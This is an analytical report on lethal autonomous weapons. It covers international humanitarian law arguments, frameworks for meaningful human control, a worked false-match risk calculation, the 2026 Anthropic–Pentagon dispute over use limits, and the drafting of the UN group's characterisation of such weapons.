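The ICRC illustrates the second premise with a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he plans to sell them, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires that a person be considered a civilian in cases of doubt. Soldiers also find these cases hard, but they can draw on whatever they know about the man, the base and recent events.

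The ICRC's argument rests on the law, which places the duty to judge on people. This makes it more careful than the common short version, "machines cannot judge". In the ICRC's view, every strike is an attack that begins when the user activates the weapon, so the user must judge it then, perhaps hours before the weapon detects anyone.

Defenders of the weapons reply that they should be compared with real soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry, and sometimes kill civilians as a result. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that a robot could do better, partly because it has no life to protect and can hold its fire until the evidence is clear. The law might even favour such a robot. According to the ICRC, the duty to take precautions may require an army to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if that would reduce harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, an army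 might have to choose an autonomous weapon if it spared more civilians.

This is a serious reply, but it tends to confuse hitting a target accurately with choosing the right one. A drone can accurately strike the wrong person. Armies can get much of the precision from last-mile guidance while a person still picks the target. It is also doubtful how well the software would perform in war. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2022) described machine learning systems as "brittle", meaning that they can fail unpredictably in real situations. An enemy will try to cause such failures with disguises, false signals and hacking, so a weapon will usually perform better on a test range than in battle.

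The strongest argument for autonomous weapons concerns jamming. If no pilot can keep a radio link and the alternative is to shell a whole village, a drone that picks out armed men by itself might kill fewer civilians. This may be true of some future weapon, but it's an empirical claim, and the argument for it relies more on hypothetical weapons than on combat records.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of legal violations, which is a weaker claim than saying every use would be unlawful. On a fortified strip of front with no civilians for kilometres, most of the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters would disappear, but the weapons could still attack fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender.

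### Surrendering and wounded fighters

Lawyers describe fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). A fighter's status can change within seconds. In sensor data, a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to aim his. A wounded man may lie still, wave his arms in pain, or crawl towards the enemy to get help.

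No single gesture of surrender has legal force everywhere. The ICRC notes that Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate. People work out what the flag means from the situation, but the programmer of an autonomous weapon would have to decide in advance.

The designer would have to choose between a weapon that kills some of the wounded and one that healthy enemies can easily fool. If the weapon spared anyone who lay still or raised both hands, it would spare snipers, who lie still anyway, and other soldiers would soon learn to do both whenever a drone appeared.

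Artillery poses a problem for campaigners who object that autonomous weapons can't recognise surrender. A gun crew 20 kilometres away can't see anyone surrender either, and the law does not require it to stop firing in case someone wants to. Additional Protocol I protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, but a distant gunner often can't tell. Campaigners therefore need to explain why the law should expect more of a drone.

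A drone approaches its victim with a camera, so a pilot who was watching would see raised hands and have to break off the attack. If software replaced the pilot, nobody would be there to recognise the surrender, and the victim would lose a protection that applied to piloted drones. This is a good argument for requiring a human decision wherever a sensor gets close enough to show one person's behaviour, but it's less persuasive for weapons that replace unobserved shellfire.

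Using many drones together adds to the concern. IHL forbids "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a swarm unable to recognise the helpless might break this rule, depending on the circumstances and manner of use, because its drones could keep striking people whom earlier strikes had already wounded. The rule would be much harder to apply to a single drone with one warhead.

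### The accountability argument

Before the November meeting, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warned that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for violations of the law. Their concern rests on the principle that a court can fairly punish someone for an unlawful killing only if that person intended it, foresaw it or ought to have foreseen it. The commander who launched the weapon did not choose the victim, the programmer may have finished work years earlier and known nothing of the attack, and a court cannot punish the machine. An autonomous weapon might therefore kill in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it, and leave no one whom a court could fairly convict.

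The usual reply is that the commander is responsible. The ICRC's legal paper doesn't address accountability, but it supports this reply by insisting that a human always decides to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. American policy also requires a human decision for which someone can be held responsible. The Congressional Research Service explains that the human judgement required by the Pentagon's directive includes determining that people will use the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

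"Command responsibility" is a slightly misleading name for this. In law, it makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits drones only by analogy, because a drone is not a subordinate and commits no crimes. The commander's own conduct is a stronger basis for liability. An officer who sends a V2U drone to hunt over a crowded market has launched that attack, just as if he had shelled the market.

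This covers reckless commanders, but not a careful commander whose weapon fails in a way nobody expected. Ordinary weapons leave the same gap in criminal responsibility. If a guided bomb's steering jams and it hits a school, perhaps nobody has committed a crime, though the state may still owe reparations. Autonomous weapons would widen the gap, because software would make the mistakes about who is a target that are now made by soldiers, whom a court can question. A sergeant who has heard only that the army tested the weapon can do little to check it.

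The accountability argument therefore supports the ban on unpredictable weapons more than the ban on anti-personnel ones. A commander can fairly be held accountable only for effects he could anticipate, whether the victim was the target or was standing beside one. The argument also supports a more modest request from Human Rights Watch, which wanted the draft to restore a deleted requirement that the effects of LAWS be traceable and explainable. The Zaporizhzhia investigators had such a trace only because the computers they found were unencrypted.

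### The dignity argument

Better software would weaken the other two arguments, but not the ethical one. In its 2021 position, the ICRC objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". The Italian research centre L'Osservatorio, summarising the ethical case of humanitarian organisations, lists the loss of human agency, the loss of human dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility as separate harms. It connects them to the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

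The argument starts from the moral premise that, even in war, respect for a human being requires someone to recognise the target as a person and decide that this person may die. An autonomous weapon kills whoever matches a pattern in sensor data, without anyone making a decision about that person. On this view, the killing wrongs the victim, even if he was an enemy soldier who could lawfully be killed.

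It is unclear whether a soldier killed by a sensor-triggered weapon is wronged more than one killed by a shell. The crew that shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and no one decides where each fragment goes. If deciding to fire on the people in that trench shows them enough respect, an officer who activates a drone over the same trench for five minutes seems to make much the same decision. Supporters of a ban can answer that the gunners decide about particular people who are there now, while the officer decides about a description that anyone might come to fit. That difference is real, but it is one of degree and shrinks as the area and time are reduced, so a ban "in all circumstances" needs further justification.

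Tank crews are another problem for the argument. If death by target profile denies people dignity, it does so to a crew whose tank matched the profile. In a 2020 report, which the ICRC (2021) quotes in its background paper, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute accept that the same ethical concerns could arise over military aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people inside. Paragraph 35 bis leaves all of these out. This is easy to defend on legal grounds, because a tank remains a military objective while a person's status may change from one minute to the next, but it is hard to defend on grounds of dignity alone.

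Perhaps for this reason, the ICRC's emphasis has changed. In 2021 it put "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" before the law when it justified the anti-personnel ban. In August 2026 it began with violations of IHL and added two practical dangers. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. Stop Killer Robots regrets that talks in general increasingly concentrate on legal compliance, and warns that the wider importance of human control "risks being downplayed". But the ICRC's approach probably works better in negotiations, because a government that rejects the moral argument can still accept the legal and practical ones.

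### Scientists and AI developers

Some of the people who build the technology have also asked for limits. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published open letters in 2015 and 2017. The ICRC counts 4,502 AI and robotics researchers, 26,215 other scientists and experts, and the founders and chief executives of 100 companies in 26 countries as signatories to the two letters.

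The 2015 open letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, in order to prevent an arms race. The word "offensive" would exempt a ship's close-in gun. The 2017 letter from company founders asked the parties to the CCW to find a way to protect people from these weapons, but did not prescribe a particular ban. The signatures are good evidence that many specialists distrusted the technology or feared its spread. They are weaker evidence about whether the weapons would break the law of war, which most roboticists don't study.

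In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to hold to its own policy for military users, which barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used its models.

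That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. No treaty or American statute bans autonomous weapons as a class, so a right to all lawful uses would include them, and Anthropic could set the limit only by contract.

Anthropic's reasons were narrower than the campaigners'. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department on making it more reliable and said that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. This argument resembles the case against unpredictable weapons, but it does not support paragraph 35 bis and would no longer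 apply if the models became reliable enough.

The department denied that it wanted what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But under the Pentagon's directive, human involvement can end with the decision to deploy the weapon, so his statement does not rule out weapons that select their own targets. The dispute was also about future uses, since in April the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the department had put Claude or any other frontier model into an autonomous weapon.

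The department mainly objected to a supplier having any say at all. The US District Court for the Northern District of California says that at a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

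Emil Michael, the under secretary who conducted the negotiations, gave a specific example, declaring that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to depart from a limit. If so, his worry was reasonable, because no commander should have to telephone a supplier during a battle. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) answered the general charge by saying that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

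Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split. On 27 August the district court struck down one designation, along with the wider bans, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It also found that the company did not fit that law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply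 updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request, arguing that companies will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Catholic theologians also filed in support (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the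 court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. No decision had become public by early December.

Until the court acts, the surviving designation remains in force, and contractors who rely on Claude for federal work run a legal risk. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Even if Anthropic won completely, the department would not have to buy Claude again or accept the company's limit on autonomous weapons, and it could buy from a supplier with no such limit.

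## What would human control have to include?

A promise of human control commits a government to little until someone defines what that control consists of. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, speaking for Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, in its doctrine on unmanned systems, the same ministry had imagined a drone that fires based on data from its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal", provided the software properly assessed the rules of IHL.

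Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) put the two statements side by side and introduced a stricter standard, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token control. Someone always sets a few parameters before an autonomous weapon operates, so without that word a minister could describe almost any weapon as controlled.

### Article 36's two lists

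The 2013 paper set three requirements. The people planning and launching an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and the reasons for treating any specific object as a target. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

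Read strictly, the demand for information about each specific object rules out every autonomous weapon, since the user never learns beforehand which object it will strike. Article 36 (2016) dropped that demand in a paper for the Geneva talks, which lists four elements:

- **Technology.** The weapon should be predictable and reliable, and its users should be able to understand how it works.
- **Information.** Users should know what outcome the commander wants and wants to avoid, what types of object will trigger the weapon, and what surrounds the targets.
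- **Judgement and action.** A person should decide to activate the weapon while the information is still fresh, and there should be potential to intervene in time.
- **Accountability.** This should extend beyond the commander to the people who build and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

Under Article 36's revised list, users had to know which types of object the weapon would attack, but no longer why it attacked a particular one. A well-confined autonomous weapon could therefore pass. The list became stricter about stopping an attack. Article 36 had not asked for any means of doing so in 2013, but now thought one might be necessary for weapons that operate for a long time.

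Article 36 says control also weakens as the area and duration of an attack grow, partly because the commander's intentions may change before the weapon strikes. The setting matters too, since a user may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small town.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who then chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, started from human psychology. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. Automatic thinking is fine for riding a bicycle but dangerous for judging targets, because people thinking this way suppress doubt, build a story out of fragments and ignore missing evidence. An observer may mistake farm workers loading muck rakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until somebody checks and sees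 that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes time and attention, and stress disrupts it. Sharkey therefore judges each way of dividing the work between human and machine by whether it lets the human deliberate.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal, if the person knows the current situation and can stop the attack |
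| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Could be acceptable, if the person has time to assess them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, where nothing happens without a person's consent, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. He supports this with an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles. But he also warns that operators may accept the top item on a ranked list, so the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less firm than it appears in the table. An operator with ten minutes and good pictures may examine a single suggested target more carefully than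 a hurried operator examines a list of five.

Sharkey's objection to a veto is stronger, because a veto undermines IHL's presumption of civilian status. An operator who is still in doubt when the time runs out has in effect allowed the attack. His example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war and killed three airmen.

If applied to all weapons, the scheme would forbid the automatic mode of a warship's close-in gun, because the crew can only veto its attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the same committee, made the scheme more flexible with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part states which of Sharkey's levels, slightly modified, the law would require. Such a rule might allow control by veto for a gun firing at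 missiles over open water but require deliberation in a town. This would permit the gun's automatic mode at sea, but governments would have to agree on a rule for every important case.

### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the supervision

In June 2019 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought experts together for two days to work through fictional but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air. Drawing on this workshop, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, concluded that users need two things. They must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the place where they use it, and the use of force must reflect their own judgement and intent. Three kinds of limit can help them:

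- **Limits on the weapon** restrict its types of target, its area and time of operation, and the size of its effects. They also include fail-safes, such as a mechanism that destroys the weapon if it leaves its area.
- **Limits on the environment** keep the weapon away from civilians or civilians away from the weapon. Armies can use fences and warnings on land and declare exclusion zones at sea.
- **Limits through human–machine interaction** let people supervise the weapon, override it or switch it off. They depend on a working communication link, an interface that shows the situation, and training.

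Boulanin and colleagues found no combination of controls that suits every attack, but expected most attacks to need all three kinds. One kind can partly make up for weakness in another. An army that expects jamming can't rely on supervision, so it needs a narrower range of targets and good fail-safes. A gun crew under attack from many missiles can't assess each one, so safety depends on the gun's settings and on keeping other traffic away.

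The SIPRI and ICRC team did not think that careful design and planning could replace control at the point of use. For weapons that attack people, they expected some form of human supervision, or even a human choice of each target, to be necessary in all circumstances, because a fighter can surrender at any moment. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that armies may have to run autonomous systems at human speed.

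Boulanin and colleagues are more lenient than Sharkey about human approval of a single suggested target. They would count it as real control if the person deliberates adequately, but they regard the system as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one if the person only rubber-stamps the suggestion.

In its 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the ICRC turned these ideas into proposed treaty language and added a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake. The proposal would also allow weapons that nobody can switch off in time, if they have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that disables them. Jamming alone would therefore not make a weapon unlawful under the proposal, so long as the weapon met the other limits.

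### A worked example: searching for trucks

The figures in this example are invented. A loitering munition searches the countryside for military trucks. In every square kilometre, an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles pass each hour, and the software mistakes 1% of them for military trucks. The number of false matches to expect is:

area × hours × civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × chance of a false match

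| Search | Calculation | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres for two hours | 100 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a target profile that errs a tenth as often | 100 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.001 | 0.1 |
| The same as the first search, but with nine-tenths of civilian traffic kept out | 100 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 4 square kilometres for ten minutes | 4 × 1/6 × 0.5 × 0.01 | about 0.003 |

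Limits on the weapon reduce the area searched, the hours of searching or the chance of a false match, and limits on the environment reduce the traffic. A supervisor who stopped half the mistaken attacks in time would halve the number that go ahead. If the errors are independent, the wide search has about a 63% chance of at least one false match, and the small search about 0.3%.

The software is no more accurate in the small search, which looks 300 times safer because it covers 1/300 as many square-kilometre hours. An army that ran 300 small searches would cover as many square-kilometre hours as one wide search, and should also expect one false match.

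Tight limits help mainly by changing what the army must do before it launches. Suppose military trucks pass a tenth as often as civilian vehicles, and the software recognises every one of the trucks. The wide search should produce ten correct matches for its one false match. The small search has the same ratio, but would find no military truck about 29 times out of 30. A sensible officer would launch it only with good reason to expect a truck in those four square kilometres. The army would first have to find out roughly where its target is, which is the kind of information Article 36 asked for. An officer would also have to reassess the situation before each launch.

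An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one type of vehicle. Software with a 1% error rate might never mistake a car for a target but always mistake one model of civilian truck. If twenty families flee through the small area in trucks of that model, the munition will mistake all twenty for targets, though the formula predicted almost no false matches. A single munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it can hit only one truck, but a swarm could hit them all, which is a good reason for the ICRC's limit on engagements.

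Even with perfect data, the calculation leaves out the people walking beside a real military truck. It also can't determine how low the risk must be, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. A risk of 0.003 might be too high for destroying one empty truck but acceptable for stopping a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. On proportionality, Article 36 wrote that there is "no way of explaining where the tipping point in this balance sits".

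### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Dutch-based philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what makes such a judgement effective when a machine carries it out. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the way its users decide, and set two conditions for control.

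The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record isn't enough to meet this condition, because it also covers what the system would do if the facts were different. If children were in the target area, the system would have to detect them and change its behaviour. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the presence of snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It gave correct answers until it was shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, a weapon that recognised tanks by the mud around them might pass every test and then fail in a dry field.

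The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think only the commander is responsible for its attacks, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. No single person has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

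On this account, a person can control a weapon from far away and long before it strikes, and a human decision just before each attack isn't always necessary. But official targeting procedures aren't enough to guarantee control, because they may require a general to consider the software's legal limits, the risk of hacking, the operators' training and how to switch the weapon off without ensuring that the general can do so. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that an unsupervised weapon attacking on a changing, unstructured battlefield would fail this test for human control.

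This version of meaningful human control also separates control from good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still exercises meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. A treaty that required only this kind of control would cover commanders who use weapons carelessly but do little about those who deliberately attack unlawfully, who would still be accountable under the ordinary rules of IHL.

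The two conditions are difficult to put into practice. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on AI development, noted that nobody had yet described the general system properties that would help engineers apply them. It is also unclear whose reasons a system should track. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system can track the reasons closest to it perfectly and still fail to track more distant ones. For example, a drone that obeys its operator's order to hit trucks on a road might defeat the general's plan to leave that road open for refugees. A deeper problem, raised by Kozlovski (2025) in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, is that reasons don't always favour one choice. Two conscientious officers might disagree about whether destroying a bridge justifies the risk to a nearby house, in which case software has no single right answer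 to track.

Tracing would be easier to write into military rules because an army can name the responsible person and test what that person knows about the weapon.

### Is the standard too vague to be law?

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a clear definition the phrase risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The difference matters for a C-RAM gun defending a base, because its commander controls the system with a switch but doesn't select any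 of the incoming shells it fires at.

Article 36 has never claimed that the phrase "meaningful human control" settles the matter, and its paper *Evaluating human control* calls the phrase a placeholder. The paper argues that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states agreed on the elements. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers a different adjective, but in giving it Article 36 concedes that the phrase can't serve as a rule by itself.

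A better defence is that IHL already relies on open standards. It forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions without giving figures for either. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, sees advantages in an imprecise standard when states are regulating a new technology by consensus. She also wants a minimum that every interpretation must meet, so that human control adds to distinction, proportionality and precautions and never undermines them. For example, requiring human control shouldn't oblige an army to use a weapon that would kill more civilians.

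"Human control" is only partly comparable to "excessive" and "feasible". Over decades, military manuals, court cases and public arguments have given those words some shared meaning. Much less of this material exists for human control, and secrecy will slow the development of a shared meaning. In 2013 Article 36 pointed out that Britain published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement.

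*Command Responsibility* (2021), an American law article, notes that ambiguous terms can help win diplomatic consensus. But governments can then accept the same words and continue incompatible practices, a mismatch like the one between the British minister and his own ministry's doctrine. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, the phrase was still the preferred term when delegates from more than 140 countries met in Vienna in 2024. A year later, Kozlovski still described its legal meaning as vague and contested.

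The objection succeeds against a treaty clause that requires only "meaningful human control", but it is much weaker against one that also obliges armies to limit targets, area, duration and the number of engagements. Investigators who recover a drone's computer might find its search area and expiry time, but they can't recover how well an officer was thinking. Some vagueness would remain, because states couldn't sensibly set the same maximum area for the open sea and a city.

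### The comparison with artillery

Sharkey says that a commander or operator should have "full contextual and situational awareness", be able to react to changes, and have a means of rapidly stopping the attack. A law that required this for every weapon would ban a good deal of ordinary artillery, because a gun crew often can't see what it is shelling and can't call back a shell in flight.

Horowitz and Scharre make a similar point about air combat. A pilot may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. They consider this meaningful human control and think that any usable standard must fit the weapons armies already have. Their own standard, which a competent gun crew can meet, requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and properly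 tested weapons in the hands of trained people.

Supporters of human control can accept this and still object to many autonomous weapons. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) relates control over a projectile to the time between a decision and its effects, and to what might change during that time. For a shell, the time is short and the place is fixed. Suppose a shell endangers everything within 200 metres and flies for one minute, with the same invented traffic as before. The expected number of civilian vehicles entering the danger area during the flight is 0.126 square kilometres × 1/60 of an hour × 0.5, or about 0.001. By comparison, the small search for trucks had an expected 0.003 false matches and the wide search 1.0.

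By this rough measure, limits on area and time could bring an autonomous weapon to about the standard of a single shell, but the wide search would fall far short of it. The comparison makes both weapons look slightly safer than they are. Gun crews usually fire many shells, and may hit civilians who were there all along. The figure for the drone is right only if its software errs no more often in battle than in tests.

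Another difference is that software errors can multiply. Horowitz and Scharre note that a failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets. A badly made shell usually lands in one wrong place, but a bad target profile affects every munition that carries it. This justifies asking for more testing and a way to halt the attack, even where the law requires neither of a gunner.

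Supporters disagree about whether the standard demands more than existing law. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that treats human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey the law as it stands. The other school wants a separate rule, under which a weapon that met every existing requirement would still be illegal without meaningful control. That rule needs a moral argument, such as the argument from dignity, because it would prohibit even weapons that comply with IHL. Roff and Moyes (2016) ask how far existing practice should shape expectations for the future, given that human control over some present weapons is already limited.

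### Judgement or control?

The United States prefers to require "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control. Judgement means deciding well, while control means being able to carry out the decision. An officer who carefully studies an area and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but given up control. It is also possible to have control without judgement, as when a guard controls the trigger but fires whenever a light comes on.

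The best argument for the American wording is that control over a machine has no value in itself. A missile that steers itself may carry out an officer's decision more faithfully than one the officer steers by hand. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly moves the focus away from control, to command. Before deployment, commanders would write directives to govern the autonomous system, and they would take responsibility for what follows.

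The ICRC can answer the argument about the missile without giving up the word "control". In its view, IHL requires control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. A missile that reliably hits the chosen tank meets this requirement. The reply to advance directives is that even an excellent decision goes out of date. A directive written at dawn may be wrong by noon if a market has opened beside the road. Either the weapon must stop searching before the decision goes out of date, or somebody must be able to intervene.

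"Appropriate" is the weaker part of the American phrase. The Pentagon leaves it undefined and it sets no minimum, whereas "meaningful" implies one everywhere. Article 36 cares less about the noun, and the Australian Army Research Centre quotes an Article 36 paper as treating "human judgement" and "human involvement" as the same or similar ideas. The Pentagon's directive also requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commanders intended, so in practice the two sides share some of the most useful limits. They differ most over a weapon that is still searching after its commander has changed his mind, because only some form of control can stop it then, however good the judgement before the launch.

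## How did states draft the list of functions?

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report whose paragraph 25 describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Diplomats call the description a "characterisation" because they expect to revise it if they ever negotiate a treaty. The paragraph doesn't ban or permit anything itself, but the report's prohibitions and duties of control apply only to weapons it covers, so a government could avoid all of them by keeping its weapons outside the description. IHL would still govern those weapons, as it does every weapon.

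Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, produced the first draft in 2024 and was still changing it in the final week. In that time the list of functions grew from two to three. States also added an exclusion for weapons sent against targets that people have chosen, but did not fully agree on what the exclusion meant.

### "Identify" goes out and comes back

Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces the first draft, which covered any weapon system that "after activation, can select and engage a target" by itself. This is close to the Pentagon's definition. The Chair issued new versions of the characterisation on 27, 28 and 30 August, according to *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. Some later drafts included the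 word "identify". Norway recalled in 2026 that identifying had once been an alternative to the other functions, so the draft could cover a weapon that did not identify targets.

By September 2025, the draft no longer included "identify". It described "an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could select and engage a target without intervention by a human user. Varella (2025) reported from the session in *Make It or Break It* that several delegations were content with two functions, but a few insisted on restoring "identify". Those few didn't all mean the same thing by the word.

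Some delegates took "identifying" to mean developing a target profile, while others took it to mean recognising an object on the battlefield that fits an existing profile. Two academic bodies, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University, pointed out the confusion and warned that the first meaning would radically narrow the category.

If "identify" means making the target profile, Russia's V2U drone isn't a lethal autonomous weapon, because people trained its software on the kinds of object it should attack. Neither is the Harpy, whose makers and users specify which radar signals it looks for. Only a machine that worked out for itself what kinds of object to attack would qualify, and no army is known to have one. The ICRC made this objection in Geneva, saying that the word could require every lethal autonomous weapon to be able to set its own target profile.

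The second meaning causes far fewer problems, because software can hardly choose a tank without first recognising one. But if a weapon must perform all three functions to be covered, it might be excluded when a person does the recognising, even if the machine then chooses which of the recognised objects to hit. A delegate at an earlier session wanted to prevent that, according to a transcript published by the United Nations.

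On the last day of the September 2025 session, the Chair proposed a compromise using wording from the ICRC. It restored "identify" to the list and explained the word in a subparagraph. Some delegations responded well, while others wanted more time. France warned that defining "identify" might fail as the group's long attempt to define "lethal" had. The Chair's note on the functions, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) dates to 5 September, therefore did not resolve the matter by itself.

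The next full draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), appeared on 18 December. It covered a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Subparagraph A added that a weapon stays in the category even when somebody "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

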